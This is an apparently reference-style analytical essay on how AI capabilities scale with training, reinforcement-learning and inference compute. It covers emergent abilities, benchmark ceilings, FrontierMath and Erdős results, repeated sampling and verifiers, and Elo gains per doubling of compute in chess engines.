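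When a score stays near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, it is hard to predict when it will rise. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. They listed dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network design or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

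The best-known objection is that the scoring method produces the jumps. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo consider a task whose answer has L tokens, all of which must be right. If each token is independently right with probability p, the model succeeds with probability p^L. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the success rate from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent (calculation for this reference). The model's accuracy per token improves steadily, but its score on a chart stays flat for a long stretch and then rises sharply. If p = exp(−loss) and the loss follows a power law, then −log of the success rate is L times that power law, the same form the Apple team later fitted to real benchmarks.

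Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly rather than in jumps. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks.

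Strict scoring does not explain every case. Wei's group had already considered this explanation and called it incomplete at best. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci point out in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) that several of the 2022 examples still jump when the scoring gives partial credit. They also doubt that counting wrong digits measures arithmetic. If the right sum is 9,724, the answer 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks models began to improve only after their loss fell below a certain threshold, even under continuous scoring.

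Two later studies, both described by Berti and colleagues, suggest how the two sides could each be partly right. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small networks at each of several sizes, varying the random seed. Near the critical size, the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not. The share that learned it rose smoothly with size, but a developer who trains one model at each size would see a jump. Sun and Wang found no sharp jumps in the scores of thousands of public models on twelve broad benchmarks. So a single skill can appear suddenly in one series of models, while a benchmark that averages over many skills and models rises gradually. Forecasters learn little from scores near zero or 100 per cent, because a model can improve a great deal in either range with little change in its score.

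### A wall at 95 per cent?

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025), a personal note, predicts little further benefit from scale, based on the flat top of the S-curve. Shukla fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The curve reaches 90 per cent, which he treats as a stand-in for human-level general intelligence, at 10²⁵ FLOP, and 95 per cent at 5.6 × 10²⁵. He concludes that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 points and that the curve approaches a limit near 95 per cent.

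The evidence for that limit is weak. Shukla fits the curve to just two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, but a sigmoid with an unknown ceiling has at least three constants (its ceiling, midpoint and steepness), so the result depends heavily on assumptions from other work. He takes his compute exponent, 0.34, from DeepMind's 2022 paper, but that is the paper's exponent for parameters. Its compute exponent is 0.155, far outside his uncertainty band of 0.26 to 0.42. With an exponent of 0.155, halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute, compared with about 8 times for 0.34 (calculation for this reference). A curve with the right exponent would therefore approach its ceiling much more slowly, and more of the gains would come at later orders of magnitude of compute.

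Shukla's figures also contradict the limit, because the curve would reach it at 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and no curve reaches its own asymptote at a finite amount of compute. He puts the slope at about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷, so it falls by a factor of 3.6, or 10^0.554, with each tenfold increase. The estimate of 1 to 2 points therefore applies only to part of the curve, roughly where Grok 4 is. If the slope keeps falling at this rate, the gains after 10²⁵ FLOP add up to 12/(0.554 × ln 10), or 9.4 points. Added to the 90 per cent already reached, they give a ceiling of about 99 per cent (calculation for this reference).

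Even if scores did level off at 95 per cent, flaws in the benchmark might be the cause. Krajewski and colleagues note that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answers in the key, so they offer a version of their formula with a ceiling below 100 per cent. If the key is wrong for one question in twenty, a model that knows every answer will score about 95 per cent. To find out whether the models or the key are wrong, someone would have to check the questions that the best models miss, and Shukla's note contains no such check. His figures also don't show that progress now takes an unusually large increase in compute. Going from 90 to 95 per cent halves the error rate, and on his curve that takes only 5.6 times the compute.

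### Fourteen months of FrontierMath

AI models can saturate a benchmark quickly, as they did with Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

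The first score is for the original 50 problems, and the second is for a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI published the corrected set in June 2026, in an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections make the comparison less exact, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model could have scored 58 per cent.

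Growth in training compute can't explain the rise either, unless the curve for this test is much steeper than the S-curve in the worked example. On that curve, going from 5 to 97.6 per cent takes about 2,100 times the compute (3.3 orders of magnitude). Over the fourteen months, training compute grew by a factor of only 6.5 on the long-run trend, or two on the published estimates for Grok 4 and Astra. To explain the whole rise, the steepness would have to be about 8 instead of 2 for a factor of 6.5, and 22 for a factor of two (calculations for this reference). Over the same period, developers also changed their training methods and data and could let models compute for longer on each problem.

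*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that scores can rise without larger models. It analysed about 7,000 versions of language models, most of them with publicly available parameters. For each benchmark, it estimated the score that only the top 2 per cent of models exceed at a given amount of training compute. These top scores followed an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period's models also held for the next period's. But on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, newer models repeatedly scored above the curve fitted to earlier ones.

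Zhang and colleagues also estimated the top score for models with 13 billion parameters. On the same mathematics problems, it rose from 3 per cent for the earliest models in the data to 94 per cent for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on factual knowledge, it rose only from 15 to 52 per cent, and larger models kept a clear lead. Some of the improvement on both tests may still be due to training compute, because developers can train a model of the same size on more text.

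## Returns to reinforcement learning and inference compute

Since 2024, developers have also improved their models through reinforcement learning and inference compute, which the loss curves don't include. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program marks the answers, and the training procedure makes the choices that led to right answers more likely. Gains from both methods look like straight lines on a semi-log chart, and the early gains took little compute because developers started from very little.

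*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) approximates the compute needed to generate a token as two FLOP per parameter. A model with one trillion parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to generate a million tokens, ignoring the extra compute that long texts require. Training it on ten trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30 million times as much (calculation for this reference). Someone with a single important question can therefore afford to multiply inference compute by a thousand or more, while nobody could afford to multiply training compute by that much. A company that answers millions of questions a day cannot afford such an increase in inference compute, because it would pay for the increase on every answer.

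The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer and revisit its mistakes. It can also attempt the same problem many times. Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero search a tree of possible moves, using a network to suggest which branches to follow. A more recent method runs several copies of a model as agents that divide a task between them. Extra agents don't always help. The system that Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used in *FrontierMath Erdős* can delegate work to subagents, but in an earlier test on open conjectures it was no more accurate than a basic agent with few tools.

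### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt at a problem has a small probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is close to 1 − e^(−np), so it depends on the product of n and p. A problem with p = 1/1,000 takes about 700 attempts for an even chance of success. Going from a 10 to a 90 per cent chance takes only 22 times as many attempts, so the curve for a single problem is quite steep on a semi-log chart.

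The problems in a benchmark vary widely in difficulty, which flattens the curve. The table, calculated for this reference, compares two imaginary benchmarks. In one, every problem has p = 1/1,000. In the other, equal numbers of problems have p = 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000, 1/10,000 and 1/100,000.

| Attempts per problem | Solved (%), every p = 1/1,000 | Solved (%), p from 1/10 to 1/100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
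| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 15.2 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 34.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.2 | 54.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9 | 74.5 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9 | 92.6 |

After the first step, each tenfold increase in attempts on the mixed benchmark adds 18 to 20 points, because the model becomes likely to solve one more group of problems. The slope depends on how many problems fall within each factor of ten in p. Logarithmic returns can therefore come entirely from the mixture of problems, with no change in the model.

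Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured such curves on five sets of mathematics and programming tasks, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Coverage is their term for the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in public software, one DeepSeek model's coverage rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250, above the single-attempt record of 43 per cent. The gain was about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts (calculation for this reference). For most models and tasks, the logarithm of coverage roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts. The Apple team's formula for benchmark scores has the same form, with training compute in place of attempts.

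Weak models sometimes gained the most from repeated attempts. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters went from 0.27 per cent to 57 per cent coverage on a set of mathematics problems. But no Pythia model solved any problem in a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts. Repetition helps only if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is large enough for a success to occur within the budget.

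Several attempts with a cheaper model can also solve more problems than one attempt with an expensive model, and cost less in total. Brown and colleagues ran the DeepSeek model five times on each SWE-bench Lite problem and solved 29.6 per cent for a total of $10.80. One attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51. At equal inference compute, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 70 billion on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model nearly always did better on the programming contest problems.

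### Picking the right answer

High coverage is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Software tests can do this for programs, and proof checkers can do it for formal proofs. For most other questions, the usual substitutes are a vote among the answers or a second model that scores them. Brown and colleagues tried both on mathematics problems without an automatic check. As the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. The share for which the best selection method chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

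Voting stops helping because more votes only make the model's most common answer clearer. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, a vote among ten thousand attempts will almost certainly choose the wrong one.

A checker that makes occasional mistakes has a similar limit. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is right with probability p / (p + f(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on a single attempt. If p is 1/1,000 and f is 1 per cent, that probability is 9 per cent, however many attempts the model makes (calculation for this reference). A checker is useful on hard problems only if the fraction of wrong answers it accepts is well below the model's success rate.

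### The o1 charts and the price of an answer

In September 2024, OpenAI published the first log-linear curves for a reasoning model, o1, though Brown and colleagues had published similar curves for repeated sampling two months earlier. In one of OpenAI's two charts, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rises from about 20 to 80 per cent as inference compute increases a hundredfold, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. Ord finds roughly the same slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. Other combinations of model and benchmark level off sooner.

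In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord compares o1's chart with those of Brown and colleagues, which come from simply repeating attempts. Both are nearly straight between 20 and 80 per cent, so the shape alone does not show that o1 uses extra compute more cleverly than repetition does. Ord guesses that it does, but wants developers to plot their models beside brute force and human performance. A method that multiplies every p by the same factor only moves the curve to the left. He would be more impressed by a higher plateau or a steeper slope, such as human experts achieved when the evaluation organisation METR gave them and several models more time for machine-learning research tasks.

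Ord makes a similar complaint about o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, which scored 88 per cent on ARC-AGI a few months after o1 had reached 32. The high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times the inference compute of o1's low-compute version, and OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark. Each task cost the high-compute version about $3,000, while an untrained person would do it for $3. In April 2025, Ord (2025) noted that the benchmark's organisers had raised their estimate for o3's low-compute version from $20 to $200 per task, and he presumed that the high-compute figure had risen to $30,000. On either set of prices, the high-compute version cost 150 times as much as the low-compute version and scored 12 points higher, at 88 per cent rather than 76. That is a gain of 5.5 points per tenfold increase in cost, though the error rate also halved (calculation for this reference).

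Ord argued that o3 previewed what would be affordable in about five years, because he expected the cost of a fixed result to fall fourfold a year. Later estimates of the fall are higher. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts it at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. For example, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to answer about 27 per cent of FrontierMath problems in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million to do about as well that December, at about a third of the cost. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, calculates a median fall of 73 times a year in the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks, though his estimates vary enormously with the method. A thousandfold reduction takes about five years at Ord's rate, three to four years at Epoch AI's rates and about 19 months at Ruiloba Portilla's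 median (calculation for this reference). Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models behind part of this decline. Even so, a high price at launch is a poor guide to what an answer will cost two years later.

### The Erdős runs

Adamczewski and Bloom tested models on 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

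Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, many of them with larger budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved five of the 68 problems across all attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000. That is two and a half times as many solutions as in the benchmark run, at about eleven times its cost of roughly $20,000. These two results do not make a scaling curve, because budgets and agent set-ups varied between attempts and some problems got more attempts than others.

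The first point is also less exact than it looks. Astra had no published price at the time, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered it at another model's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that used up the $300 budget had therefore cost $545 to $572. They corrected the score by excluding a third solution, which had cost $405. But the run appears to have cost about $37,000, and for that amount it produced three solutions (calculation for this reference). The remaining budget shown to Astra during the run was also wrong, which may have affected how it paced its work.

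The repeated attempts show the spread in difficulty that flattens such curves. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but the cost of the first varied from $47 to $271. It solved a third problem in two of four attempts, and two others in one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 attempts at 56 other problems. At 95 per cent confidence, those failures are compatible with an average success rate of up to 1.7 per cent per attempt. A hundred attempts at each problem would solve about 82 per cent of the 56 if they all had that rate, but only a few if those few accounted for the whole average (calculations for this reference). The data are therefore consistent with very different returns to the next tenfold increase in spending.

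Some of the other problems were solvable. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI, and many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. This count doesn't show how the number of solutions grows with spending on one model, so it can't extend the curve either.

Whether such spending is worthwhile depends on what one answer is worth. With a reliable checker, the expected cost of a solution is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate about $10,000 per solution for the benchmark run and consider this arguably modest for an important open problem. Across all attempts, the average was at least $44,000 (calculation for this reference). A proof has to be found only once, and then anyone can use it, so a mathematician or a company may reasonably pay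 thousands of times the usual price for it. A benchmark average doesn't reflect this value, because it counts a problem that nobody could solve before the same as any other. The case for such spending is much weaker for routine work, where people already supply answers cheaply and users need new ones every day. Even when an answer is valuable, costs can still rise steeply, since the next problem may need ten times as many attempts.

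### Exchanging training for inference

A developer can reach the same performance with more training compute and less inference compute, or the reverse. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect their own two sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards of different sizes, then varied the number of positions a model could examine before each move from 1 to 512. On the largest board, a model trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the inference compute.

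Jones had expected search during a game to take much less compute than training. He suggests that search has a great advantage because it only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise. But training improves play in every later game, whereas the result of a search is useful only once.

Training and inference compute can replace each other only within limits. A program must examine at least one position, so beyond some point extra training saves no more inference. Villalobos and Atkinson extended the Hex experiments and found that weak players needed a little over 1.6 orders of magnitude more inference compute to save one order of magnitude of training compute. The rate almost reversed near perfect play, and at perfect play the exchange was no longer possible. For language models in 2023, they expected one to two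 orders of magnitude more inference to save about one order of magnitude of training on most tasks. Where a program could check answers with little compute, five to six orders of magnitude more inference could save three to four of training, but they had seen this only in coding and formal mathematics.

Ruiloba Portilla has more recent data for language models. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio of his two figures is 14.4, or 1.16 orders, which is almost exactly the rate Jones found for Hex. If the less-trained models were about a third the size of the others, as the compute-optimal recipe suggests, each of their tokens took less compute, and the ratio in FLOP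 was nearer five (calculations for this reference). The comparison also mixes models from different developers and dates, so the close agreement with Hex may be luck.

Returns can still diminish when two resources are scaled together. Suppose that performance rises with the logarithm of both training and inference compute, at Jones's exchange rate. A gain that would take ten times as much training compute alone then takes 3.5 times as much of both, and the next equal gain takes another factor of 3.5 (calculation for this reference). The combined curve is considerably steeper but still logarithmic, and the saving lasts only while both inputs keep growing. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* likewise describes diminishing returns outside the exchange's useful range, which is often a few orders of magnitude.

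The plateaus in Ruiloba Portilla's data support the same conclusion. In every half-year period, the average score of the top models stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, although that number has generally grown over time. Models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller. On SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points per extra token, but on some easier benchmarks the smaller one gained as much or more. Running a weak model for longer is therefore a poor substitute for more training compute on difficult tasks, where developers most want further progress.

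### Scaling reinforcement learning

OpenAI's other o1 chart plots accuracy on AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning. Ord points out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that its slope is about half as steep as that of the inference chart. A hundredfold increase in compute took accuracy from about 33 to 66 per cent, so going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times the compute, compared with 100 times for inference. OpenAI's training curves for o1 and o3 together show a similar slope, rising from 26 to 88 per cent as compute increases 10,000-fold.

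Ord finds two more comparisons that fit his rule. o3, which he estimates had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. On two other benchmarks, GPT-5 matched o3's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. Ord infers that tenfold increase from the pattern itself, so the GPT-5 comparison adds little independent support.

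Reinforcement learning has poor returns partly because its training signal carries little information. In pre-training, the model gets a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

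While reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training, scaling it up improved models with little increase in total compute. If reinforcement learning uses r times as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r). With r = 0.01, the total rises by only 9 per cent. With r = 1, it rises 5.5 times, and at larger values almost ten times. A chart that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch suggests that the model had already reached r = 1. Ord concludes that the period of gains for little extra compute is nearly over, which is part of his case for slower progress.

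His most dramatic estimate is that another improvement like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He starts from a hundredfold increase in pre-training for each generation and equates this to about 1,000 times as much inference compute, citing both Jones and Epoch AI. He then doubles the orders of magnitude to get the figure for reinforcement learning. But Jones's factor of 15 for each tenfold increase in pre-training gives 225 instead of 1,000, and doubling those orders of magnitude gives about 50,000 instead of a million. If compute for reinforcement learning grew fivefold a year, reaching the lower figure would take 6.7 years instead of 8.6 (calculations for this reference). The correction therefore saves only about two years, and either increase would be extremely expensive.

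Epoch AI's objection to the slope itself could matter more. Its February 2026 reply to Ord notes that the o1 chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reproduces a later version that gives relative values and shows that both axes cover a factor of 100. But the slope may depend on the training method. Epoch AI cites experiments at much smaller scale in which one method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, another common method. Doubling the slope halves the number of orders of magnitude of compute needed for the same gain. That would reduce the required increase from 50,000-fold to about 225-fold and bring reinforcement learning level with inference on Ord's comparison (calculation for this reference). OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning more efficient when it cost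 so little.

AIME scores may also miss part of what reinforcement learning contributes. Ord and Epoch AI agree that it helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. Ord attributes most of the improvement in the first reasoning models to this, and gives an example in which chains of thought became about 30 times longer. Epoch AI says that reinforcement learning has also made some tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute. For such a task, p was effectively zero before training, so no number of attempts would have produced the same result, and the exchange rate between reinforcement learning compute and inference compute is undefined.

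## Elo ratings and the case of chess

Benchmark scores flatten as they approach 100 per cent, so it can be hard to tell whether the models or the questions have reached their limit. Ratings based on contests between players have no maximum. The best known is the Elo rating, which chess organisations use to rank people and programs. Chess also has one of the longest records of how extra computing power affects performance. For over forty years, programmers have been measuring how much stronger an engine (a chess-playing program) becomes when it has twice as long to compute.

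### From rating points to odds

The Elo system gives each player a number, R, and uses the difference between two players' numbers to predict the result of a match. Player i's expected score against player j is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, relate this to a model in which each player has a strength γ and player i's expected score is γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j). The two formulas agree if R = 400 log₁₀ γ. The ratio of the strengths then gives the odds, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

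Suppose that each doubling of compute adds r points. A player with C times as much compute as its opponent then leads by r log₂ C points, and its odds are

10^(r log₂ C / 400) = C^(r/120),

because 400 × log₁₀ 2 is about 120. A rating that rises with the logarithm of compute is therefore the same thing as odds that rise as a power of compute. At 70 points per doubling, the exponent is 0.58, and ten times the compute gives odds of 3.8 to 1. At 120 points per doubling, the odds are proportional to compute (calculations for this reference).

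Jones describes a toy model that produces this last case. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as much compute as its opponent draws two-thirds of all the numbers, so it wins two-thirds of the games. In his Hex experiments, players gained about 500 points per tenfold increase in training compute, or 150 per doubling, which is slightly more than in the toy model. He speculates that a Hex player in effect has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

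### A scale without a top

The Elo scale has no highest value, but a player's rating can have a limit. Chess has a best possible way to play, and an engine that found it could not improve with more compute. How many points today's best engine is below that limit depends on how often it would lose to a perfect player. If it drew nine games in ten and lost the tenth, the perfect player would score 55 per cent and be 35 points ahead. If it lost half of its games and drew the rest, the gap would be 191 points (calculations for this reference).

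Elo ratings measure only differences between players, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction. Jones set perfect play in Hex at zero, which gave weaker players negative ratings. The rating gap between random and perfect play is a property of the game. In Hex, it grew by about 500 points each time he made the board one cell wider and longer, so a larger game has more room for improvement.

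A perfect player's rating also depends on its style and its opponents. Dailey, Hair and others, in *Elo Increase per Doubling*, an online discussion among chess programmers, consider a player that uses a complete database of correct results for every chess position. If chess is a draw with perfect play and this player chose at random among moves that keep the draw, it might draw many games against quite weak players. An equally perfect player that steered towards positions its opponents found difficult would beat most of the same players and get a much higher rating.

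### What engines gain from thinking longer

Most chess tests keep the program the same and vary its thinking time, so they measure returns to inference compute. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, estimated in the early 1980s that each doubling of speed was worth about 100 points, although gains shrank once ratings passed about 2,000. Engines have since gone well past 3,500, so the early flattening did not mean a limit was near. The usual rule later became about 70 points per doubling.

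Strangmüller (2016) tested the rule in *Doubling of time control* by matching the engine Komodo 9.3 against copies of itself with twice as much time. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, each match had 3,000 games from 1,500 opening positions. Starting from about ten seconds per game, eight successive doublings added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 Elo points. The exponent in the odds formula therefore fell from 1.2 to 0.42 (calculation for this reference). No single value of r describes the whole range, and extrapolating from very fast games alone would greatly overestimate the gains from later doublings.

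The computer-chess site rebel13.nl ran a similar test in 2021 with two of the strongest engines of the time. Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55, 47, 44 and 34 points over four doublings of thinking time, starting from an average of one second per move. Stockfish 14 gained 37, 35, 15 and 27. Weaker engines gained more. Fruit 2.1, rated about 1,000 points below Stockfish, gained 121 points from the first doubling and 112 from the last.

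Blass (March 2026) claims in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubling their speed. He gives no test results, and neither do the programmers who replied. His claim fits the direction of the earlier measurements, but "almost nothing" might mean 2 Elo points or 20, and the gain surely depends on how long the engines already think. One programmer noted that if doubling never helped, an engine could halve its time repeatedly without playing worse.

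### Why the gains shrink

Draws account for much of the decline. If a share d of the games ends in draws, a player that wins all the other games scores 1 − d/2, which limits the rating gain that a match can show. The table applies this to Dragon's matches against copies of itself. The last three columns were calculated for this reference from the scores and draw rates on rebel13.nl. The gains differ slightly from those above because they come only from direct matches between neighbouring time limits.

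| Seconds per move | Draws (%) | Gain (Elo points) | Largest possible gain | Wins per loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 against 1 | 75.8 | 52 | 86 | 4.1 |
| 4 against 2 | 80.0 | 43 | 70 | 4.3 |
| 8 against 4 | 81.0 | 35 | 67 | 3.3 |
| 16 against 8 | 91.9 | 24 | 28 | 11.5 |

In the last match, the version with more time could have gained at most 28 points, even if it had never lost. It lost so rarely that its ratio of 11.5 wins per loss is very uncertain, but the ratios show no sign of shrinking gains. Stockfish's ratios were 5.2, 4.2, 2.2 and 4.4, also without a steady decline. Fruit's was 3.6 in the first match and 3.5 in the last. Excluding draws, the top engines benefited from extra time about as much as an engine 1,000 points weaker.

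Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, suggested replaying drawn games until somebody wins. Larry Kaufman of the Komodo team replied that when ratings are calculated from wins and losses alone, the gains do not shrink with more time and may even grow. The table supports the first half of his claim. But ignoring draws can make a small practical advantage look very large, since an engine that wins 7 games in 100 and draws the rest would get an infinite rating lead.

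We would also expect draws between near-perfect players if chess is a draw with perfect play. Rating-list data in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* suggest that the draw rate depends much more on the average strength of the two engines than on the difference between them. The Stockfish test results in *Useful data* provide more direct evidence from endgames. They compare versions of the engine with and without tables of perfect play for positions with up to six pieces. The tables added about 15 Elo points to versions from before Stockfish adopted a neural network, but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15. Perfect knowledge of these endings therefore adds little to the strength of a recent engine, though the result does not show how well the engine plays positions with more pieces.

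Balanced openings may make engines look closer to perfection than they are. An engine can make several small mistakes in a balanced position and still draw, but one mistake may decide a game that starts near the border between a win and a draw. Kaufman estimates that with such openings, the gain on ordinary ratings is about half the gain on a rating that ignores draws. If he is right, testers could recover much of the missing gain by changing the starting positions.

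The gain from more compute also depends on an engine's design. At one second per move, Stockfish 14 and Dragon 2.5 had ratings only 13 points apart, but the first doubling of that time added 37 points to Stockfish's rating and 55 to Dragon's. The two engines should have gained about equally if the gains depended only on how close an engine was to perfect play. Stockfish 11, which judged positions by hand-written rules, gained more from every doubling than Koivisto 6.0, a weaker engine that used a neural network. An engine that judges each position better can leave fewer errors for a deeper search to correct.

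Developers may also tune engines for the short games they use for testing. The Stockfish project, for instance, fits its model of winning chances to test games with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. A change that helps only in games lasting hours could easily fail such a test. This explanation is plausible but has the weakest support. A proper test would tune the same engine separately for short and long games and compare the gains. Draws are the best-supported explanation of the 2021 results, although near-perfect play from balanced openings remains possible.

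### Estimates of a ceiling

Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, predicts that no human or engine will ever exceed 4,000 points. He argues that chess is a draw and that a sufficiently strong player can always hold one. Many experts believe the first claim, but nobody has proved it. Together, the two claims would imply that ratings have a ceiling, but Friedel offers no measurement that places it at 4,000. In the discussion that Blass began in 2021, Ed Schröder recalculated a rating list without draws and got 4,098 for Stockfish 13. A list with draws put its successor at about 3,700. Whether an engine has passed 4,000 depends partly on how the list treats draws.

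Extrapolations of the draw rate give lower ceilings. One of Friedel's readers used this method around 2010 to estimate that perfect play would rate about 3,800, and now thinks 3,700 may be closer. In the discussion of Strangmüller's test, Kai Laskos likewise predicted that Komodo would always draw against itself at 3,700 to 3,800 points and gain nothing from another doubling. By November 2020, Stockfish 12 had reached about 3,700 on one list and had lost only 13 of 1,390 games. Laskos then withdrew his general claims because the results depend on the openings, the opponents and the formula for draws. He added that a perfect engine could rate lower than an imperfect one that is better at tricking its opponents.

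Others have fitted curves to the shrinking gains to estimate a ceiling on ratings. Don Dailey, one of Komodo's developers, got ceilings of 4,210 for Komodo and 4,174 for another engine, Critter, and at first found the agreement remarkable. He then repeated the Komodo fit with fewer measurements. With seven measurements the ceiling was nearly 5,000, and each additional one lowered it by 200 or 300 points. Adam Hair's estimates for a third engine, Gaviota, rose from 3,701 to 4,578 as he added three levels of search effort. Dailey concluded that the formula was probably wrong. Komodo and Critter may have agreed so closely only because he stopped both tests at a similar point.

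Strangmüller's data have the same problem. A participant in the discussion fitted an S-shaped curve with a ceiling 863 points above the starting level, or 97 points above the last measurement. If each doubling instead adds a fixed fraction of the previous gain, the fall in gains from 144 to 51 points implies a fraction of 0.86 and a ceiling about 320 points above the last measurement (calculation for this reference). Both curves have a ceiling by construction, so fitting them to the data cannot show that one exists.

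### AlphaZero and games with fewer draws

Tests of AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, measure returns to training compute instead of thinking time. Neumann and Gros trained players with networks of many sizes for Connect Four and Pentago, two games about forming a line of pieces. In both games, strength grew as the 0.55th power of training compute when the network was the best size for the compute used. That equals 66 Elo points per doubling of compute (calculation for this reference), close to the old chess rule, although the two figures describe different kinds of compute.

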